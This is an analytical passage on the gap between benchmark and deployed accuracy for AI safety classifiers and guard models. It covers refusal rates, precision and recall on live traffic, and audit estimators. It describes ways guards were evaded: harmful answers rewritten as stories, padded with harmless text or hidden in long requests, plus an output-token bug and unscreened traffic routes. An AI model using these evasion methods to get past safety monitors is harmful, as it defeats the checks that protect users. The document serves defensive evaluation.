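Removing the directions that identify the dataset caused an average loss of 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information in the dataset-identifying directions was therefore also useful for recognising attacks, which helps to explain why the problem is hard. Results varied widely between datasets, with a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent.

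Fomin did not search every possible setting of these methods, so a better-tuned version might work. Until someone finds one, developers can use leave-one-dataset-out testing to estimate the gap but not to close it. The estimate will be too small if the datasets were built in similar ways, and it could be too small or too large if they are unlike the product's traffic.

### Ten guard models on 145 new prompts

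Fomin trained the probes and so knew exactly what was in their training data, but developers who use a ready-made guard model usually don't know what it was trained on. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* tested ten such models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 prompts written for the study. Every model for which the paper reports a comparison was less accurate on the new prompts. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

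The study suggests that models may have trained on the public prompts but acknowledges that its results can't prove this. Chance can't plausibly explain Qwen Guard's drop, since the margin of error on 145 prompts is about eight points. But the two sets differ in at least three other ways.

One difference is that about 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. (The study's table of sources contains an error: it lists a total of 510 acceptable prompts, but the column adds up to 610. These percentages use 800 harmful and 500 acceptable public prompts, which fit the study's other totals.) A model that rarely flags anything will lose accuracy when harmful prompts become more common, even if it still flags the same share of each kind.

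Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B is such a model. It was right on about 97% of acceptable public prompts and 22% of harmful ones. If those rates stayed the same, its accuracy would be

- on the public mix: 0.615 × 22% + 0.385 × 97% ≈ 51%
- on the new mix: 0.931 × 22% + 0.069 × 97% ≈ 27%

Its measured accuracy on the new prompts was 24.8%, so the mix alone accounts for nearly all of its drop in accuracy. The same calculation gives very different results for other models. All of these results are approximate because the study doesn't report how each model did on the ten acceptable new prompts.

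| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop in points | Drop expected from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | At most 1 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 2 to 3 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | About 24 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | About 5 |

The mix therefore explains little of the drop for the two most accurate models. It also affects how the models compare. LlamaGuard-3-8B's error rates may hardly have changed, even though it appears to generalise poorly. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B appears to generalise best, but its accuracy was low to begin with. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

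The new prompts are also harder. Many public prompts are openly harmful requests, while the new ones are framed as academic research, security tests or ordinary business. According to the study, its choice of prompts may favour styles of attack expected to succeed. Difficulty varies widely even among the public prompts. Averaged over the ten models, error rates were 9% to 28% on categories from JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark, and 55% to 57% on two collections of jailbreaks. The study lists 291 prompts that at least seven of the ten models got wrong. At least 146 of them must have been public, because only 145 prompts were new.

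Finally, the new labels may reflect a different definition of harm. In one example that the models were supposed to refuse, a customer pleads for a refund after the return period, citing a death in the family. A shop might want its chatbot to refuse, but a guard model trained to detect violence or weapons would not be expected to flag the message. The study's annotators agreed strongly with each other, which shows that they applied the same standard, but the guard models may have been built for a different one.

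Stating the new standard in a prompt may not solve this. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general and specialised models as safety judges. The models could learn from new information, but they were generally unlikely to change a verdict when given a definition of safety that differed from their own.

Separating contamination from difficulty would take four groups of prompts: public and plain, public and subtle, new and plain, and new and subtle. If models did worse on new plain prompts than on equally plain public ones, contamination would be a likely cause. If they did equally well on both groups of plain prompts but worse on subtle prompts from both sources, difficulty would be the better explanation. The study mainly compares public prompts of mixed difficulty with new subtle ones, so its results can't separate the two effects.

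Accuracy can also drop sharply when none of the test prompts are new. Harsh and colleagues tested the smaller, 4-billion-parameter Qwen Guard on two public sets that contain only harmful requests, so the balance of harmful and harmless requests is the same in both. It caught all 103 requests from HarmBench but only 55% of the 154 from StrongREJECT. The next four models in their ranking caught at least 99% of the requests in each set. Qwen Guard's training data may have included one set and not the other, but a classifier won't necessarily score well on a set just because it is public.

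The guard-model study's results give little support to its proposal that a classifier may generalise better if its accuracy stays stable when its instructions are reworded. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only one point across seven prompt templates, the smallest range of the five models tested, but it dropped the most on new prompts. A developer can't use stability under rewording as a substitute for testing on another source.

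### Rankings transfer better than thresholds

The probe that Luo and colleagues tested still ranked requests fairly well on WildJailbreak, but its F1 at the original threshold fell to 0.559. The best possible threshold for WildJailbreak would have recovered much of that loss, giving an F1 of 0.678. Luo and colleagues reached 0.667 without any WildJailbreak labels by recalibrating the scores on held-back examples from the original source. The original threshold was therefore a poor choice even before the data changed, because the probe's scores were not true probabilities.

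Recalibration did not always help. On prompts translated out of English and back, it raised the average gap between the probe's predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies from 4 percentage points to 17, although the probe still ranked the prompts almost perfectly.

Thresholds that aim for a fixed false-positive rate can fail more severely. A developer with few harmful examples might collect acceptable prompts and choose a score that only a small share of them exceeds. Luo and colleagues found that this method worked well on the original data and nearly as well as the best threshold on paraphrased prompts. On WildJailbreak, it caught 3% of harmful prompts, while a threshold suited to that dataset would have caught 25%. A strict threshold depends on the few highest-scoring acceptable prompts, and acceptable prompts' scores are distributed differently in WildJailbreak. Even the better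 threshold would have missed three quarters of the harmful prompts, so the classifier's weaker ability to rank harmful prompts above acceptable ones also mattered.

The type of probe also affected how well ranking transferred. Two simple linear probes and one based on decision trees all had an AUC of about 0.98 on the original source, but on changed data the linear probes averaged 0.55 and 0.64, and the tree-based probe averaged 0.75. An artefact in the Japanese translations may account for part of the difference.

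Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, found a much smaller loss of ranking. They trained four classifiers on 18 datasets of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, then tested them on held-out examples from those datasets and on nine further datasets, including ToxicChat, a 2023 collection of real conversations between users and AI. The false-positive rates below follow from their reported precision and recall.

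| Classifier | AUC, same sources | AUC, new sources | Recall, same | Recall, new | False-positive rate, same | False-positive rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on single words | 0.990 | 0.951 | 62% | 40% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| BERT | 0.994 | 0.945 | 92% | 75% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| DeBERTa | 0.996 | 0.976 | 96% | 91% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 | 0.994 | 0.969 | 86% | 76% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

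Zizzo and colleagues fine-tuned the small language models BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2. DeBERTa, the best of four classifiers on new sources, lost only two points of AUC and five of recall, but its false-positive rate rose about sevenfold and its precision fell from 98% to 53%. Harmful prompts were rarer in the new data, at 3.5% compared with 16%. If DeBERTa's error rates had stayed the same, this alone would have lowered precision only to about 89%, so most of the fall came from the higher false-positive rate.

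Accuracy was misleading for the random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees. Its accuracy rose from 93.8% on the original sources to 97.9% on the new ones, but its recall fell from 62% to 40%. A classifier that flagged nothing would have been 96.5% accurate on the new data.

These classifiers may have transferred better than Fomin's probes because their training data and the new datasets contained similar attacks. The training data included a large collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online, and one of the new datasets consists of a well-known type of jailbreak from the same period. Zizzo and colleagues also question whether current public datasets are varied enough to show how well a defence generalises.

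Prompted classifiers can have the same problem, with the wording of the prompt in place of a threshold. Fomin tested Llama-3.1-8B with four prompts for detecting injections hidden in data, and recall ranged from 11% to 93%. With the highest-recall prompt, which told it to act as a security analyst, the model wrongly flagged 18.9% of acceptable inputs overall but 91.1% of one set of harmless emails. A developer who measured false flags only on other text would not have known that the classifier was unusable for email.

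### Outputs in a different style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested how guard models respond when a chatbot's answer changes in style but not substance. They took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People then labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the originals in at least 99% of cases.

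Bulleted lists made little difference. Stories caused three of the four guard models to miss more harmful answers.

| Guard model | Harmful answers missed, original | Missed as stories | Acceptable answers flagged, original | Flagged as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

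Each percentage comes from 50 answers, so WildGuard's increase is five answers and could be chance. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more answers, which is harder to attribute to chance because the test compares two versions of the same answers.

The three models that missed more harmful answers also flagged fewer acceptable ones. This would happen if the story style lowered all their scores, in which case a lower threshold for stories could catch some of the missed harmful answers. The style might also have made harmful and acceptable answers harder to tell apart. Eiras and colleagues report verdicts at one setting rather than AUC, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

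WildGuard's accuracy fell from 93% to 91%, while the share of harmful answers it missed rose from 2% to 12%. Accuracy changed little because fewer false flags offset most of the extra misses, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen little sign of the problem.

Changes meant to mislead the guard models caused far more errors than a change of style. When Eiras and colleagues surrounded the answers with harmless text, WildGuard missed all 50 harmful answers. The HarmBench classifier missed no more than before in that test, but it missed 94% when much longer text was added to the end of an answer. WildGuard had been the most accurate of the four on the original answers, so its lead there did not predict how it would handle manipulated ones.

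### Long requests after training on short ones

Developers can anticipate changes in request length, and Kramár and colleagues compared several ways to prepare for them. The classifiers below performed similarly on short attacks but very differently on attacks hidden in very long requests.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
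| Attention probe, trained on short requests | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long requests | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe using the highest local average, trained on short requests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a prompt | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The attention probe's weighted average dilutes a short harmful passage in a long request. Training the probe on long requests largely solved this, but took 22 times the resources. Kramár and colleagues got a similar result with fewer resources by having the probe compute weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keep the highest one. Harmless text elsewhere in the request then has less effect.

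This solution only addressed length. The same probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories or other narratives. The attention probe trained on long requests missed 29% and 36% of these attacks, respectively. No classifier in the study was best on every kind of data.

General language models prompted to act as classifiers can also have this problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest of the three Gemini models tested, missed more than half of the long attacks but only 11% of the short ones.

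Kramár and colleagues also measured how much selection on development data helped when the test data differed. They trained each type of probe 100 times and selected one run. On the test data, the selected run's weighted error was lower than the median run's by 0.8 percentage points on average, but by only 0.3 for the typical probe type. The choice of probe type mattered more, since the median run of the best type had a weighted error 3.9 points lower than the median run of a simple linear probe. The run that did best on the test data was often much better than the selected one, and they suggest that a development set with a better mix of data might have narrowed the gap.

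## What developers report after deployment

Few developers publish both a pre-release score and a live-traffic figure for the same classifier. When they do, the live figure is usually the share of traffic that the classifier flags, which they can count without labels. Recall on live traffic is much harder to measure because someone first has to find the harmful outputs that the classifier missed.

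### Refusals on public chats and on live traffic

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures, for guard models it calls Constitutional Classifiers. They are named after the constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content that a language model uses to generate training examples. For the first version, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) took the pool of harmless examples from outside contractors rather than Claude's users, so live traffic was a new source of data for these classifiers.

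On 5,000 sampled conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Treating this as a simple count of 19 in 5,000 gives a 95% interval of about 0.23% to 0.59%. The real uncertainty may be larger because the increase is a difference between two refusal rates.

The paper's best-known result is for an early prototype. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of red-teaming, nobody found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten test questions. That prototype refused far more often than later versions. Sharma and colleagues used automated attacks to test the newer classifiers, which had the 0.38-point increase. With these classifiers, the model refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them.

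For the 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues report production refusal rates for four systems. They use "exchange classifier" to mean a classifier that reads the output together with the request.

| System | How they set the threshold | Refused in production |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and outputs | To refuse 0.1% of WildChat | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | To refuse 0.1% of WildChat | 0.038% |
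| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | Larger one: to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. Smaller one: to flag the vast majority of red-teaming examples | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a guard model | Not stated | 0.050% |

For the first three systems, refusal rates estimated from WildChat were the right order of magnitude but 1.4 to 2.8 times the actual rates. A developer who planned for 1,000 refusals per million exchanges based on WildChat would have seen between 360 and 730.

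The third comparison is less direct than the first two. The larger classifier receives only exchanges that the smaller one has flagged, so the pair may already have refused less than 0.1% of WildChat. The paper gives no WildChat figure for the fourth system, so that system cannot be compared.

Some of the difference could come from chance in setting the threshold. If the developers had used 10,000 WildChat conversations, a 0.1% refusal rate would mean only ten were flagged, and the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With a million conversations, chance would hardly matter. The traffic probably matters too, because people who used a free public chatbot may ask different things from Claude's users. The systems also guarded different Claude models, so we can't tell from the table how much of the drop from 0.073% to 0.038% came from the better classifier.

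The final system's 0.05% comes from a month of shadow running (December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026), in which the classifier scored live traffic but didn't block anything. Shadow running is a good way to measure a distribution gap because the traffic is real. But users who never see a refusal have no reason to reword their requests, so it can't measure how people respond to the classifier. The production rates for the other systems come from the first week after deployment, which also leaves little time for users to adapt.

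Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported earlier, and call the earlier figure a refusal rate. It is actually the increase over the unguarded model's refusals, which isn't quite the same quantity. If a classifier flags an exchange that the model would have refused anyway, the flag counts towards the 0.05% but wouldn't have counted towards the 0.38 points. The two figures also differ greatly in precision. At a rate of 0.05%, a sample of 5,000 conversations would contain only two or three flags.

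A fairer baseline is 0.073%, the rate for Anthropic's later implementation of the old design. Most of the fall from 0.38% therefore happened before the design changed.

### What a refusal rate leaves open

Cunningham and colleagues sometimes describe the fall in refusals as a lower false-positive rate. But refusals include correct ones. With prevalence π, recall r and false-positive rate f:

share flagged = πr + (1 − π)f

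A refusal count gives only the left-hand side, and many combinations of values on the right produce the same total. Each row below describes a classifier that flags 500 exchanges per million, or 0.05%.

| Harmful exchanges per million | Recall | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 500 | 20% | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 420 | 16% |

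The refusal rate is so low that even if every flag were wrong, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.05%. This is strong evidence that the final system rarely disturbs ordinary users. It isn't evidence about recall, because a broken classifier that flagged 500 random exchanges per million would have the same refusal rate.

Some groups of users can also meet refusals much more often than the average user does. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and the fine-tuned guard models to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and found that the probe still flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guard models did. Researchers in biology or chemistry could therefore notice a difference that doesn't show up in the average.

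### Past attacks and new ones

Cunningham and colleagues' best probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4% on a fixed set of about 7,000 past red-teaming exchanges, and the larger guard model from the two-stage system did slightly better. Expert testers still found new jailbreaks that got past the two-stage system across the test questions.

The fixed set was better protected against leakage than many. It contained only exchanges from red-teamers whose work the developers had never used for training, so the classifiers hadn't learned those people's habits. The developers did use it to tune the weights of the probe and guard model (0.55 and 0.45 in the deployed system), but equal weights did nearly as well, so the tuning probably didn't inflate the score much. The larger problem is that testers can invent attacks that no past collection contains. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying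 only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to overfitting on limited test cases.

Fresh red-teaming avoids this problem but finds very few successful attacks. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Testers found 13 in about 695,000 queries against the oldest system and one in about 198,000 against the newest. If both systems were equally vulnerable, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 in the newest. Some of the questions and rewards also differed between the two tests. The newest system may well be the most robust, but these counts alone are weak evidence of that.

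### OpenAI's abuse-image classifier

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. It screens uploaded photographs as well as AI-generated images. OpenAI also published a model card, a document that explains how developers built and tested a model. ROOST, a launch partner that makes free safety software, calls the model card the first for a classifier of this kind in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

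OpenAI's model card (2026) separates offline from online evaluation and includes a section on how to understand precision online. According to ROOST, the card explains why precision on real traffic can look very different from precision on a held-out set. One reason is that abusive images are far rarer among ordinary uploads than in a test set.

The images used to train and test the classifier may also differ from those it has to find after deployment. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on restricted data from past cases, through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the US reporting hotline. Earlier tools and investigators had already caught those images, but the classifier's job is to find images that nobody has identified before.

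The online result is a comparison with OpenAI's existing tool. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI evaluated it on images that users had uploaded and estimated that it would need 48% fewer flags to catch about as many abusive images. OpenAI also said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. This last figure follows from the other two. If N is the number of abusive images found and F the number of images the old tool flagged, then

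new precision / old precision = (N / 0.52F) / (N / F) = 1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9

The ratio is consistent with precision rising from 5% to about 10%, or from 40% to about 77%. These would mean very different workloads for a team that has to review every flag.

A comparison like this is practical on live traffic because it needs labels only for images that at least one of the tools flagged. It can't measure recall, though, because it leaves out abusive images that both tools miss. The new tool finds about the same share of abusive images as the old one, but that share could be, for example, 60% or 90%.

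Three companies also tested the classifier on their own material before launch. Newsroom America gives one result from each.

| Company | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| fal | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material | Roughly precision, above a high threshold |
| invideo AI | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | How often a flag led to enforcement |
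| SafetyKit | The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations | Recall for one category |

These figures are not three estimates of the same accuracy. fal's percentage could understate precision if some of the other flags were for known abuse material. At invideo AI, more than one in four flags could have been correct if reviewers confirmed some cases without banning the user. SafetyKit's figure depends on which cases the company already knew about. The results do show that the classifier was useful on other companies' platforms, which an offline test couldn't have established.

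The most worrying figure is for recall by estimated race. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups in the card. Chance could explain the gap only if very few abusive images were tagged as showing Black people. With 100 of them, the 95% interval around 61.3% would run from roughly 50% to 70%, still below the figures for the other groups.

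A single recall figure would have hidden this difference between groups. It would also depend on each group's share of abusive images, as with the English and French outputs earlier. If recall averages 87% for everyone else, overall recall is 84% on a platform where the first group makes up a tenth of abusive images, and 79% where it makes up three tenths.

ROOST adds that the classifier also performed worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI had not tested it on video. Other developers of such classifiers don't publish model cards, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, so outsiders can't tell whether their tools have smaller or larger gaps.

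### Agreement with a stronger classifier

Developers who lack human labels can compare a classifier that uses little compute with a more capable one. Anthropic did this for self-assessment, a prompted classifier in which Claude judges its own conversations. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude replies with a verdict, the kind of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation.

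Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that, on Claude Fable 5, their self-assessment method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

The 78% measures agreement with a stronger classifier rather than recall, because that classifier's flags stand in for the harmful conversations. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 700 of them plus 300 acceptable ones. Self-assessment then flags 780 of those 1,000 flagged conversations.

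- In the worst case, the 780 include all 300 acceptable conversations, and self-assessment also misses the 300 harmful ones that the stronger classifier missed. It has caught 480 of 1,000, so its recall is 48%.
- In the best case, the 780 include all 700 harmful conversations, and self-assessment also catches the other 300. Its recall is 100%.

Agreement of 78% is compatible with both. The range narrows as the stronger classifier gets more accurate, but someone has to measure that accuracy against human labels. Two language models from the same company may also have the same blind spots, so their agreement would stay high while both missed the same harmful conversations.

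The false-positive rate may have a similar problem. If it includes every flag that the stronger classifier didn't also raise, some of the flags it counts as false could be correct. Zhang and colleagues say that since June 2026 self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so the other methods' verdicts are incomplete.

A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking, because it would produce about 10,000 false flags per million acceptable conversations. That is 20 times as many as all the flags from Anthropic's production classifier in its shadow run. But self-assessment covers more kinds of harm, and its priority score lets human reviewers start with the most serious conversations.

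### A random day of posts

Social media researchers faced these problems before most chatbots had harm-screening classifiers. They have measured how well classifiers perform on a random, labelled sample of real traffic, which AI developers seldom report.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a random sample of the posts published on Twitter on September 21, 2022, in eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Annotators labelled the posts for hate speech whether or not a classifier had flagged them, so both misses and false flags can be counted. Public hate-speech classifiers did much worse on this sample than on the academic datasets normally used to test them, and did worst on non-European languages.

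Part of that drop follows arithmetically from hate speech being much rarer in a random day of posts than in most academic datasets. But Tonneau and colleagues also found that the content differed. The classifiers had trouble telling hateful posts from merely offensive ones, and the groups attacked most often in real posts weren't the ones academic datasets concentrate on. Neither problem would show up in a held-out test set drawn from the same academic data.

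The study is a limited guide to AI outputs because people wrote the posts, many of the classifiers were older and smaller than today's guard models, and a single day may not represent a year. Still, its design comes closer than any other in this literature to measuring deployed accuracy directly.

When building OpenAI's moderation service, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also judged that public datasets probably differed a great deal from the company's production traffic (*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*). They therefore labelled examples from that traffic and trained on them. Because harmful texts were rare, they used the current classifier to pick examples likely to be informative, instead of relying only on random ones.

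OpenAI released a labelled test set with that work and still uses it. In its 2025 report on gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI compared the released models with Safety Reasoner, its internal model for screening content.

| Test | Larger released model | Safety Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Test set from the 2022 research (F1) | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| ToxicChat (F1) | 79.3% | 81.3% |
| OpenAI's internal test (all policies correct) | 46.3% | 52.2% |

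The two models are tied on the old public set but almost six points apart on the internal test. The internal measure is stricter, so the gaps aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer who looked only at the old set would have had no reason to prefer either model. Despite their name, the "Production Benchmarks" in the same report test whether a model gives unsafe answers when someone uses it as a chatbot, not how well it classifies.

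### Traffic that the classifier never sees

All of these figures assume that the classifier runs. If c is the share of harmful outputs that reach a working classifier, then

recall of the whole system = c × recall on the outputs it reads

A classifier with 80% recall that receives only 95% of harmful outputs catches 76% of all harmful outputs. A labelled test set cannot measure this drop in recall, because the classifier receives every example in the set.

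Some developers deliberately run their larger model on only part of the content. OpenAI finds Safety Reasoner too slow and expensive to run on everything, so smaller classifiers decide which content it assesses. Anthropic's probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the guard model during the shadow run. The larger model's test-set score is at best an upper limit on the share of harmful content the whole system catches, because the larger model can't catch anything the filter doesn't pass on. If the filter passes on 95% of harmful outputs and the larger model recognises 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%.

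Other gaps in coverage are accidental. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed that the company's classifiers against biological weapons had not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic's records of flagged traffic couldn't reveal the problem.

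Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. According to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), staff checked the remaining 62 by hand and found none that had given an attacker actionable help.

This is reassuring about the 62 transcripts. Staff read all of them, so there is no sampling error. The uncertainty is about the millions of exchanges that Sonnet 5 did not flag, and it depends on a prompted classifier's recall on traffic that nobody had labelled. The review also searched what people wrote, not Claude's answers, so it could have missed harmful answers to requests that looked innocent.

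The formula above can overestimate how much a classifier catches when attackers know about a gap in screening. Constantin reports Anthropic's assessment that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors. If half of all harmful outputs had gone through an unscreened route, a classifier with 80% recall would have caught only 40% of the total, even if that route carried little ordinary traffic.

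Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, describes a second case, in which a few contractors obtained an access key that let them talk to the model Claude Mythos Preview without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. According to Mowshowitz, the company's main worry about the longer gap is that similar mistakes may exist elsewhere.

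A system can also fail to stop an output that its classifier correctly flags. During Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. As a result, one participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question, although the classifier had flagged the answers. Cunningham and colleagues found other bugs that worked as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole system as users will encounter it.

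## Estimating deployed accuracy when most traffic is unlabelled

To measure recall on live traffic, a developer has to estimate how many harmful outputs the classifier missed. In the running example, with 1 harmful output in 1,000, the classifier flags 10,790 of a million outputs, 800 of them correctly. The other 200 harmful outputs are among the 989,210 unflagged outputs, which reviewers would normally never read.

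### Verification bias

Medical statisticians use the term verification bias for the error that arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis mainly in patients who tested positive. The test then seems to miss fewer cases than it does.

Checking some unflagged outputs doesn't remove the bias unless the developer also weights the results. Suppose reviewers label 2,000 random flagged outputs and 2,000 random unflagged ones. On average, they find about 148 harmful outputs in the first group and 0.4 in the second. Pooling the two groups gives a recall of 99.7%, although the true figure is 80%. The pooled figure is too high because each label in the first group represents about five outputs, while each label in the second represents about 495.

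User reports can't replace the missing labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content violating its policies. These estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, and reports are unreliable partly because some users don't report content they were looking for. People who ask a chatbot for something harmful likewise have little reason to report the answer.

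Reviewers who check only what a classifier flags will not find the cases it misses. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated quality check on an agent that takes food and drink orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch of generated tests, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. These were ordering errors rather than harmful outputs, but reviewing only flagged conversations would have found none of them.

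### What a random audit can find

Suppose the classifier didn't flag 989,210 outputs, 200 of which are harmful, and reviewers read a random 2,000 of them. On average, they would find 2,000 × 200 / 989,210, or 0.4, harmful outputs. To estimate the total number of misses, the developer multiplies the number found by 495.

| Harmful outputs found | Chance | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
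| 0 | 67% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 495 | 62% |
| 2 | 5% | 989 | 45% |

No possible result gives an estimate near the true recall of 80%. The most likely result, finding no harmful outputs, is also weak evidence that the classifier works well. By the rule of three, up to 0.15% of the unflagged outputs, or about 1,480, could still be harmful. Recall could then be as low as 800 / 2,280, or 35%.

A much larger audit would narrow the estimate of recall. Reviewers who read 50,000 unflagged outputs would find about ten harmful ones, and finding exactly ten would give a 95% interval for recall of about 69% to 89%. At one minute per output, the reading would take more than 800 hours.

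### Sampling suspicious outputs more heavily

Many missed outputs probably score just below the threshold, so reviewers can find more of them by reading more high-scoring outputs. The developer then corrects for the uneven sampling by weighting each label by the inverse of that output's chance of selection:

estimated misses = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

The sum runs over the sampled outputs, where yᵢ is 1 if output i is harmful and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that output i is sampled. A harmful output with a 1-in-20 chance of being sampled counts as 20 if it is sampled and 0 if it isn't, so on average it counts once. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and it is unbiased if every output has a known, nonzero chance of being sampled and the reviewers' labels are right.

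Suppose the developer uses half of the 2,000 labels on the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged outputs and the other half on the remaining 969,210. The gain depends on where the 200 misses are. The table gives the standard error of the estimated number of misses.

| Misses among the 20,000 highest scores | Simple random audit | Half the labels on high scores |
|---|---|---|
| 190 of 200 | 310 | 120 |
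| 150 of 200 | 310 | 230 |
| None | 310 | 440 |

If the classifier gives its misses very low scores, as it might for an unfamiliar jailbreak, weighted sampling is worse than a simple random audit. The estimate is still right on average, but reviewers will usually find none of the misses, and each one they find counts as 969 misses.

Weighted sampling also increases the number of harmful outputs that an audit could miss. If reviewers find no harmful outputs in a sample of 1,000 low-scoring ones, the full low-scoring group could still contain about 2,900. Weighted sampling gives a more precise estimate when the scores are informative, but less protection against missed harm when they aren't.

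Pinterest has used weighted sampling every day for more than a year. Dobi and colleagues give each item a sampling weight of

w = C^ν · (s^γ + ε)

where C is the number of views, s is a risk score from an existing safety model, and ν and γ control how strongly each one counts. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance of selection above zero. In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

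Relying too heavily on the score can make the estimate less precise, because a few items with huge weights then dominate it. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%, but raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. When they simulated a risk score that became less informative, the estimate stayed almost unbiased, but the interval widened by up to 63%.

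### Labels from a second model

A developer can also have a language model label far more outputs than people could read. But when harm is rare, the model's false alarms can outnumber the real misses it finds. Suppose it detects 90% of the classifier's misses and wrongly labels 0.1% of acceptable outputs as harmful. Across all 989,210 unflagged outputs, it would find 180 misses and raise 989 false alarms. Treating all its labels as correct would put the classifier's estimated recall at 41%.

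If the developer knows the labelling model's recall r and false-positive rate f, the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects the measured rate of harm:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this gives the right answer of 200 misses, but it is very sensitive to f. If the developer assumes a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the corrected estimate is 420 when the true rate is 0.12% and −20 when it is 0.08%.

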